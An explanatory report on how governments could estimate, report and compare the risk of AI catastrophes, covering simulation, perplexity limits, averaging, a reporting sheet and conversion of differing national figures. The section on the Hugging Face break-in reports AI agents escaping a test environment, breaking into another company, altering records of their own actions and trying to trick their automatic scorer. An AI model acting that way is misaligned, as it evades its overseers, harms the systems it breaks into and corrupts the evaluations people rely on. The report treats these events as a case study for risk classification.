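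Experts gave a most likely value and a confidence interval for each factor. The researchers combined these estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the four values and records the result, then repeats this many times. Pooling the results from all the experts gives a distribution of possible yearly losses.

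Simulation avoids the common mistake of multiplying all the high values together and calling the result the upper limit. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that each factor in the example lies between a fifth of its central value and five times that value. Multiplying the four high values gives 625 times the central estimate, or $25 billion a year. But if the factors are independent, the chance that all four are that high is about six in a million. If the uncertainty is also symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, simulation gives a 90% range from $1.6 million to $1 billion a year, which is from a twenty-fifth of the central estimate to 25 times it.

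Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of the time had already raised the risk above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They estimated a significantly higher risk still for a model that could reliably complete every task in the two tests. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and neither amateurs nor skilled groups consistently gained more from AI. Of the 14 tactics in the catalogue, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though the size of the gain varied a lot within each.

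The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in two rounds with a discussion in between, but for only one scenario. To scale this up, the researchers used language models as simulated experts, and one human expert checked all the resulting values for implausible ones. The models' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but their estimates of numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were often lower, and so was their estimate of the total risk. They also gave narrower ranges, and the gap in total risk widened for harder tasks. A state that used simulated experts would therefore tend to report a lower figure with a narrower range than one that used people, even with the same method and the same AI.

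Test scores also have a ceiling. Once models complete every task, their scores can't show which model is stronger. Anthropic has had this problem in assessing automated research. It said in August that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability, Axios reported.

A larger gap for national estimates is that the cyber figures are all in dollars and cover nine chosen scenarios. Murray and colleagues designed the general method to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well, but have tested it most on cyberattacks. They don't claim it works for slow, diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. For loss of control, it is not obvious what would replace the number of attackers.

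The best argument for the method is that other people can find its mistakes. If analysts predict ten times more damage and yearly losses barely change, they know that at least one of the four factors was wrong, whereas almost any outcome would fit a prediction of "significantly" more damage. Two governments whose totals differ by a factor of 20 can also compare the factors one by one, and may find that they disagree only about how many groups would try.

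### Capability as a substitute for risk

Some proposals would limit AI capability instead of estimating harm. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

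Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes a passage the model has not seen, records the probability the model gave to each word (or part of a word) that actually came next, and calculates

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is each of those probabilities. If a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity over the two words is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower values mean better predictions.

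Perplexity has advantages for an international agreement. It takes little compute to measure, involves no guesses about terrorists, and can register progress after models have solved all the tasks in an ordinary test. States would need to use the same text and, because models divide words differently, count in the same units. Laboratories in different countries should then get almost exactly the same number when they test the same model.

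Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. This can make a model much better at finding security flaws, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

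Even a perfect measure of capability would, like capability thresholds, leave out the attackers and society's defences. Suppose two countries allow the same model, with the same perplexity. The first has the 50 groups from the earlier example and should expect 0.01 successful attacks a year. The second has five groups that each make two attempts a year, and stronger safeguards cut the success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, so it should expect 0.0001. Testing the model could not reveal this hundredfold difference. SaferAI's method makes better use of capability scores by treating them as one input among several.

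Limits on perplexity might still be worth having, because they would restrain the most capable models without requiring agreement on the probability of disaster. But a government that published only its models' perplexity would not have provided an estimate of risk.

### Means, medians and ranges

Whatever form a state chooses, it has to say which point in its uncertainty distribution it is reporting. In the simulation above, the median loss is $40 million a year. The mean is about $270 million because a few enormous results pull it up, and about five in six results fall below it. If one state published the median and another published the mean of the same distribution, the second would look almost seven times more dangerous.

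For rare catastrophes, the gap between the mean and the median can be far wider. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that a basic assumption is wrong and the risk is one in 100. The median is one in 100,000, but the mean is about one in 1,000, a hundred times higher. Nearly all of the mean comes from the 10% chance that the assumption is wrong.

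The mean is the right figure for the chance of a catastrophe because it weights each possibility by its probability, but it is less stable than the median. If the analyst raised the chance of a wrong assumption from 10% to 20%, the mean would double and the median would not change. Anthropic's change of rating may have been a shift of this kind, in which the central estimate stayed the same but the unlikely bad cases became more probable. Readers can't see such a shift in a one-word rating, but they can if they are given both the mean and the median.

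The choice between median and mean also matters when combining experts' estimates. If five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, their median is 1% and their mean is 5.2%. The figures from the Persuasion Tournament and the AI Impacts survey are medians, so a state that averaged its own experts' answers could report a higher risk than those surveys even if its experts held the same views.

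States should also separate uncertainty about the estimate from the randomness of events. Murray and colleagues' example of a useful claim is that analysts can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. Readers could easily mistake this for a 90% chance of losing $1 billion this year. Suppose the only danger is an attack with a 1% yearly chance of doing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, and an analyst certain of those numbers would be certain that it exceeds $1 billion. There would still be a 99% chance of no damage that year, so the median annual loss would be zero.

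A government can prevent most of these confusions by publishing the mean, the median and a 90% range for each threshold on its curve, and stating whether the range reflects one team's uncertainty or disagreement among several experts. It should also publish each expert's estimate, anonymously if necessary, so that other governments can calculate a different average if they prefer one.

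## Testing a shared definition and comparing three national reports

Readers can use ranges and averages only if they know exactly what each number measures. States could make this clear by attaching the same one-page reporting sheet to every estimate. Existing rules don't require such a uniform format. For example, Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice accepts risk estimates expressed as a word such as "moderate", a risk matrix or a probability distribution.

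Koessler and colleagues say that anyone setting a risk threshold must specify, among other things, the type of harm, the period, the place, the kind of causation and the baseline. The sheet below covers these and the other choices that can change a national figure. Its entries are examples for an invented state in 2027.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Severity threshold | More than 1,000 deaths, with extra figures for 50, 10,000 and 1 million |
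| Deaths counted | Direct and indirect, within two years of the first death |
| Injuries and money | Estimated separately |
| Causation | A frontier model materially contributed |
| Models | Any trained with more than 10^25 operations, and adapted versions of them |
| Causes | Misuse, loss of control and accidents, but no military operations by any state |
| One event | All harm that follows from one human decision |
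| People | Deaths anywhere count towards the threshold, and at least one victim must be a resident |
| Unit of exposure | All AI activity that could harm residents |
| Time window | 1 January to 31 December 2027, by date of first death |
| Baseline and safeguards | Total risk, with the safeguards in force on 1 January |
| Events per year (mean) | 0.03 above 50 deaths, 0.004 above 1,000, 0.001 above 10,000, 0.0001 above 1 million |
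| Uncertainty at 1,000 deaths | Median 0.001, 90% range 0.00007 to 0.015 |
| Chance over ten years | 8% for more than 1,000 deaths, 2027 to 2036 |
| Basis | Judgement of 12 experts; analysts counted each group of attackers once, not once per model |
| Left out | Discrimination, election manipulation and other harms without deaths |

Readers can check the figures in such a sheet against each other. If the 2027 rate of 0.004 a year stayed constant, the ten-year chance would be about 4%. The state reports 8%, so its analysts must expect the average rate over the decade to be about twice the 2027 rate.

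### How to test the sheet

Two careful people can reach different answers using a definition that looks precise. Statisticians test a coding scheme by asking people to classify the same items separately and measuring how often they agree. Governments could test the reporting sheet the same way. Assessors in several states would read the same files on past events, fill in the fields without conferring, and compare their answers. If they often disagree on a field, it probably needs better wording.

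Researchers who catalogue AI incidents already work this way. In the classification scheme described in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two annotators classify each incident independently before others review their work. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measured agreement between two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research, who read reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, which by convention is only "fair". Agreement was higher, at 0.56, when they assigned incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on one answer for every rating.

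The correction for chance matters a great deal for rare events. Its simplest version is

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two assessors classify 100 events. Each calls four of them catastrophes, but only two events are on both lists. They agree on 96% of events, including 94 that neither calls a catastrophe. Two people who each picked four events at random would agree on about 92%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.48. The assessors agree on only two of the six events that either calls a catastrophe. A useful test therefore needs many events close to the threshold and few obvious ones.

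The test also needs more than ten events. If assessors agree on 80% of events, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points with ten events and 11 with fifty.

MIT's trial also suggests that rewording can help. Eight AI models rated the same incidents, and four of them agreed with the human consensus on the EU risk levels less than chance would predict. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, the best model matched the agreement between the two human reviewers. They had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so they plan to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks. States should likewise test a reworded sheet on new events.

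Assessors may disagree because the wording is vague, because the file lacks the facts, or because they lean towards the answer that suits their government. The sheet should offer "cannot tell" as an answer for cases where the facts are missing. If every state supplies two assessors, disagreement between assessors from the same state points to vague wording. If two assessors from the same state agree with each other but differ from those of other states, that suggests national habits or interests.

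### COVID-19 and NotPetya

No AI event has come near the higher thresholds, so the test has to use events with other causes. COVID-19 can test how assessors classify an event's size, leaving aside its cause. The worldwide totals of reported and excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 differ by almost a factor of three, but both are well above a million, so assessors should place the pandemic in the same row whichever total they use.

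They might not agree if the threshold applied to deaths in one country. If a state had 800 reported deaths and the worldwide ratio of excess to reported deaths, it would have about 2,200 excess deaths, so whether it had suffered a catastrophe would depend on the counting method. In New Zealand, fewer people than usual died in those two years, partly because measures against the virus also suppressed other infections. An assessor there who used excess deaths would find no toll. The sheet's entry, "direct and indirect", doesn't specify which method to use.

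NotPetya tests how the sheet treats losses that cross borders. In June 2017, this malware spread from Ukraine through company networks around the world and made their data unusable. It caused no confirmed deaths, and US officials put the damage at about $10 billion. It involved no frontier model, so assessors have to imagine that one wrote and ran the malware.

All of them should answer that it was not a catastrophe as measured by deaths. The separate estimate of financial loss is harder. The worldwide loss was ten times the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but the Danish shipping company Maersk put its loss at no more than $300 million. If that had been Denmark's whole loss, a Danish assessor could answer yes by counting worldwide losses or no by counting only Denmark's. Maersk's port terminals in several other countries also stopped working, and the sheet doesn't specify whether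 to assign such losses to the terminal's country or the owner's. Much of Maersk's loss was lost business rather than damaged property, which raises the question of which kinds of loss to include.

NotPetya also shows a flaw in the "causes" field. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to the Russian military, and Russia denied it. The sheet excludes military operations, so a British assessor would leave the attack out, while a Russian one could count it as a crime. The governments most convinced that a hostile military was responsible would therefore report the least risk. A better rule would exclude only operations that the responsible state has acknowledged.

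### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

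Nobody reported a death, so every assessor would say the break-in was not a catastrophe. That agreement could hide several disagreements about individual fields.

| Field | One defensible answer | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | One, because no person chose each target | Four, because the agents entered accounts on four services |
| Start | 8 or 9 July, when the main attack began | May, when the activity that led to it began |
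| Models | All of those involved | Only released ones, which leaves out the main model |
| Cause | Loss of control | An accident during a test |
| Financial loss | None, because the agents only copied data | The cost of investigating and rebuilding systems |

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the figure of four accounts on four services comes from OpenAI. The number of agents should not affect the answer, because the sheet counts human decisions.

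The organisers can check whether these differences matter by changing the facts. Suppose the agents had broken into four hospital networks and 300 patients had died in each. An assessor who treated this as one event would record a catastrophe with 1,200 deaths, while one who treated it as four events would record no catastrophe. Altered cases like this let the organisers test the definition near the threshold without waiting for a real disaster.

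A further weakness in the sheet's definition of one event is that its rule about human decisions works for attacks but is not enough for accidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how one system can repeat the same failure many times, as when a popular chatbot's small error rate affects thousands of people. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong medical advice all year and 1,200 people die. Under the sheet's wording, the deaths are one catastrophe because they all follow from one human decision, to release the chatbot. Another assessor could count 1,200 events, because each person decided separately to take the advice. Reinsurers have a similar problem with storm damage, and often treat losses within 72 hours as one event. States could adopt a similar time limit for deaths from a shared fault.

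Officials and lawyers have already classified the real break-in under existing laws. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared it with the definition of a "critical safety incident" shared by California, New York and Illinois in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the break-in fell outside three of the definition's four categories because those require actual harm. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, and they found it arguable whether the break-in met any part of it. The hardest part to satisfy was the requirement that the deception show a materially greater catastrophic risk. In August, an official at California's emergency office told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, believes his earlier,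 vetoed bill would have covered the break-in.

In Europe, the main obstacle is that the models broke out during testing. The policy analyst Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, which exempt testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The sheet's "models" field should therefore say "released or internal". Otherwise, a European assessor might leave out the systems that companies test with the fewest safeguards.

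The facts available to assessors also changed quickly. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. By late August, METR and Redwood had found that agents altered records of their own actions, which makes the case for deception much stronger. In early accounts, the agents' apparent motive was to find answers to the test, but METR and Redwood found that they could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Even with clearly defined fields, two assessors could disagree because one used a file from July and the other a file from September. Organisers should give everyone the same file with the same closing date. MIT's reviewers similarly had to ignore outside knowledge.

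Some fields would fail no matter how good the file was. Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws make reporting depend on facts, such as deception, that may emerge only through a report. The main estimate avoids that problem by counting deaths, though "materially contributed" is still open to dispute.

### Converting three reports of 1%

A shared sheet will help with future estimates, but for some years governments will have to compare figures that use different definitions. Suppose three national reports each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%.

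| Report | What the 1% is per | Event |
|---|---|---|
| A | Each new model, with 20 released a year | More than 50 people killed or injured |
| B | Each year, for all models together | More than 1,000 deaths |
| C | A 24-year window, for all models together | Death of 10% of humanity |

To compare them, an analyst can convert each to the yearly rate of events with more than 1,000 deaths. Changing the severity threshold requires a power-law exponent, so the analyst should try at least two: 0.5 (close to the figure for wars between states) and 1 (close to the figure for international terrorist attacks).

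Report A needs two steps. Going from 50 deaths to 1,000 raises the threshold by a factor of 20, so with an exponent of 0.5 the analyst divides by the square root of 20, or about 4.47:

1% ÷ 4.47 = 0.224% per model

The second step combines the 20 models. If they are independent, the chance that at least one causes such an event is

1 − (1 − 0.00224)^20 = 4.4% a year

If the models are wholly dependent, the yearly chance stays at about 0.2%. With an exponent of 1, the first step gives 0.05% per model, so the yearly chance is 1.0% if the models are independent and 0.05% if they are wholly dependent.

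Report A doesn't state a time window, and a model might cause harm years after its release. If companies release 20 equally risky models every year, the delay makes no difference in the long run, because the harm older models do this year equals the harm this year's models will do later. If the number of releases is growing, though, the conversion overstates the current year's risk.

The calculation also treats A's 50 killed or injured as 50 deaths, which makes the result too high. If only a third of A's events killed more than 50 people and the rest qualified through injuries, the 4.4% result would fall to about 1.5%. To correct for this, the analyst would need a figure from A based on deaths alone.

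Report B already uses the chosen measure, so it stays at 1%.

Report C needs a change of window and then a change of threshold. A 1% chance over 24 years is a rate of

−ln(0.99) ÷ 24 = 0.00042 events a year

With a world population of 8.2 billion, a tenth of humanity is 820 million people, which is 820,000 times the threshold of 1,000. The square root of 820,000 is about 906:

0.00042 × 906 = 0.38 events a year

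That corresponds to a 32% chance of at least one event in a year. With an exponent of 1, the analyst multiplies by the full 820,000 and gets about 340 events a year.

| Report | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, independent models | 4.4% a year | 1.0% a year |
| A, wholly dependent models | 0.2% a year | 0.05% a year |
| B | 1% a year | 1% a year |
| C | 32% a year | About 340 events a year |

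The last figure is absurd because it would mean an AI disaster with more than 1,000 deaths almost every day, and none has happened. The arithmetic is correct, but the conversion assumes that a single curve describes the whole range of event sizes, which probably doesn't hold. The 32% looks believable but depends on the same assumption, so it deserves no more trust. Four years without such an event rule out a steady rate above about 0.75 a year, by the rule of three, so the record contradicts 340 events a year but not 0.38.

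The curve may also have a gap. If C's forecasters had in mind an AI system that either stays under control or kills hundreds of millions of people, the rate of events with more than 1,000 deaths could be the original 0.00042 a year. C would then look 24 times safer than B instead of 32 times more dangerous.

### Which comparisons survive

A and B are close enough to compare, but the ranking depends on the assumptions. A's risk exceeds B's only if A's models are largely independent and the exponent is below 1. With independent models and an exponent of 1, the two risks are equal, because the 20 models offset a threshold 20 times higher. Any allowance for A's injuries lowers A's figure further. If models share most of their causes of failure, then B's country is probably in more danger.

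Some limits can be set without guessing the shape of the curve or its exponent. Every event that kills more than 1,000 people also kills more than 50, so A's yearly chance of an event that kills more than 1,000 can't be above about 18%, the figure for 20 independent models at A's own threshold. Every event that kills 820 million people also kills more than 1,000, so C's rate of events that kill more than 1,000 can't be below 0.00042 a year. These limits are too wide to rank the three countries.

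C's report can't be ranked against the other two, because converting its rate requires assuming that one power law covers everything from 1,000 deaths to 820 million. Under that assumption, C's converted rate is higher than B's for any exponent above about 0.23, and the exponents that researchers have measured for wars and terrorism are all well above that. But the conversion also counts all the smaller events implied by C's worldwide estimate, many of which would not harm anyone in C's country.

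The easiest solution is to ask C's forecasters again, this time for the yearly chance of an event that kills more than 1,000 people, including at least one resident. Their answer might be unreliable, but it would at least concern the right event. A's analysts could similarly estimate the yearly total for all models, which would remove the need to guess how far the models depend on one another.

### Signs of a mismatch

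Reviewers often have only a headline figure and a short explanation. The following signs suggest that two reports use different definitions.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Two figures differ by about the number of models or developers in one country | One figure is an average | The total for all models |
| They differ by about the number of years in one report's window | One is yearly and the other cumulative | Start and end dates |
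| A country without AI developers reports almost no risk | It counts only models developed at home | Harm to residents from any model |
| The examples include events that killed nobody | The report uses a money threshold or counts near misses | A figure based on deaths alone |
| The rate implies several past events, but there have been none | The report counts minor incidents, or someone converted a figure too far | The original question and answer |
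| The total is lower than one of its parts | The parts use different units, or someone averaged them | The calculation |
| The risk "by 2050" stays the same every year | The window is shrinking while the yearly risk rises | A yearly series |
| The text says "if advanced AI is developed" | The figure is conditional | The chance of the condition |
| The risk falls in the year a definition changes | The new rules exclude some events | The new estimate under the old rules |

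Risk can really differ between two countries by a factor of 20, so none of these signs proves that their definitions differ. Matching figures should be checked too, because comparing ratios would not flag the three reports of 1% even if their definitions differed. For those reports, reviewers could ask each government to classify NotPetya and the Hugging Face break-in under its own rules and explain its answers. Governments with almost identically worded definitions may discover only then that one counts harm worldwide and another counts only harm at home.

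### The objection about false precision

A fair criticism of a reporting sheet is that it makes guesses look like measurements. An estimate of 0.004 events a year on an official form looks more precise than a loose statement that the risk is "about 1%". Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. Governments may also be tempted to settle on one simple score too early.

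Differences in definition add to the error in the estimates. Suppose analysts' judgement could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and unclear definitions could shift the meaning by another factor of 100 in either direction. If the two errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is a factor of about 170 either way. A shared definition would reduce that to a factor of ten. The estimate would still be poor, but evidence about AI could reduce the remaining error.

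Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, and even an absence of events can help reveal them. Murray and colleagues accept that little data yet links AI to actual harm, but they point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how common such attacks can be.

The objection is right about small differences. Suppose two countries report median rates of 0.1% and 0.3% a year, and each estimate has a 90% range that extends a factor of ten either way. If the errors are independent, there is only a 71% chance that the second country faces the higher risk, but newspapers would probably rank the countries anyway.

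A comparison can still be more reliable than the figures behind it. If analysts in both states overestimate by the same factor how much chatbots help terrorists, both figures for such attacks are too high, but the ratio between them is still right. In the same example, if three-quarters of the variance in each estimate came from errors the states share, the chance that the second country faces the higher risk would rise to 87%. States gain this advantage only if they use the same definitions and similar methods. They should still round their figures to one significant digit.

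Comparable figures may also give governments a stronger reason to understate their risk, because a high estimate would make them look worse than other states. To reduce this bias in companies' estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen, producing more of it and releasing it. States could do the same. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to steer the total towards a convenient number.

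### Harms that are hard to count

A measure based on deaths can also miss other harms. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Paeth and colleagues discuss, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. The accusations caused severe financial hardship, and many children went into foster care. A similar scandal involving a frontier model would not appear in an exceedance curve for deaths. The AI Incident Database records harms to society as a whole, but its editors find them among the hardest to analyse and compare, because the effects may not be visible in any one person.

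Koessler and colleagues think regulators might reasonably start with harms that are easy to measure, as long as they also attend to other harms and work on suitable metrics for them. A government that did only the first could come to treat its death estimate as its whole AI risk and move money away from preventing other harms.

One alternative is to rate several harms side by side. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* distinguishes ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and human rights violations, and scores severity from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") using quantified criteria. A state could publish such a profile next to its curve. Agreement between MIT's two reviewers was low, which is a reason not to merge the scores into one number or rank countries by them until more people have tested the scale. Ziosi and colleagues add that discrimination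 and human rights violations are hard to capture even with rough categories.

The "left out" field is therefore one of the most important on the sheet. It should name the harms that the estimate excludes and point to a list of serious events in which nobody died. The AI Incident Database already includes near misses, such as driverless cars that ran red lights without hitting anyone. The Hugging Face break-in would be prominent on such a list, but it would add no deaths to the main estimate for 2026.
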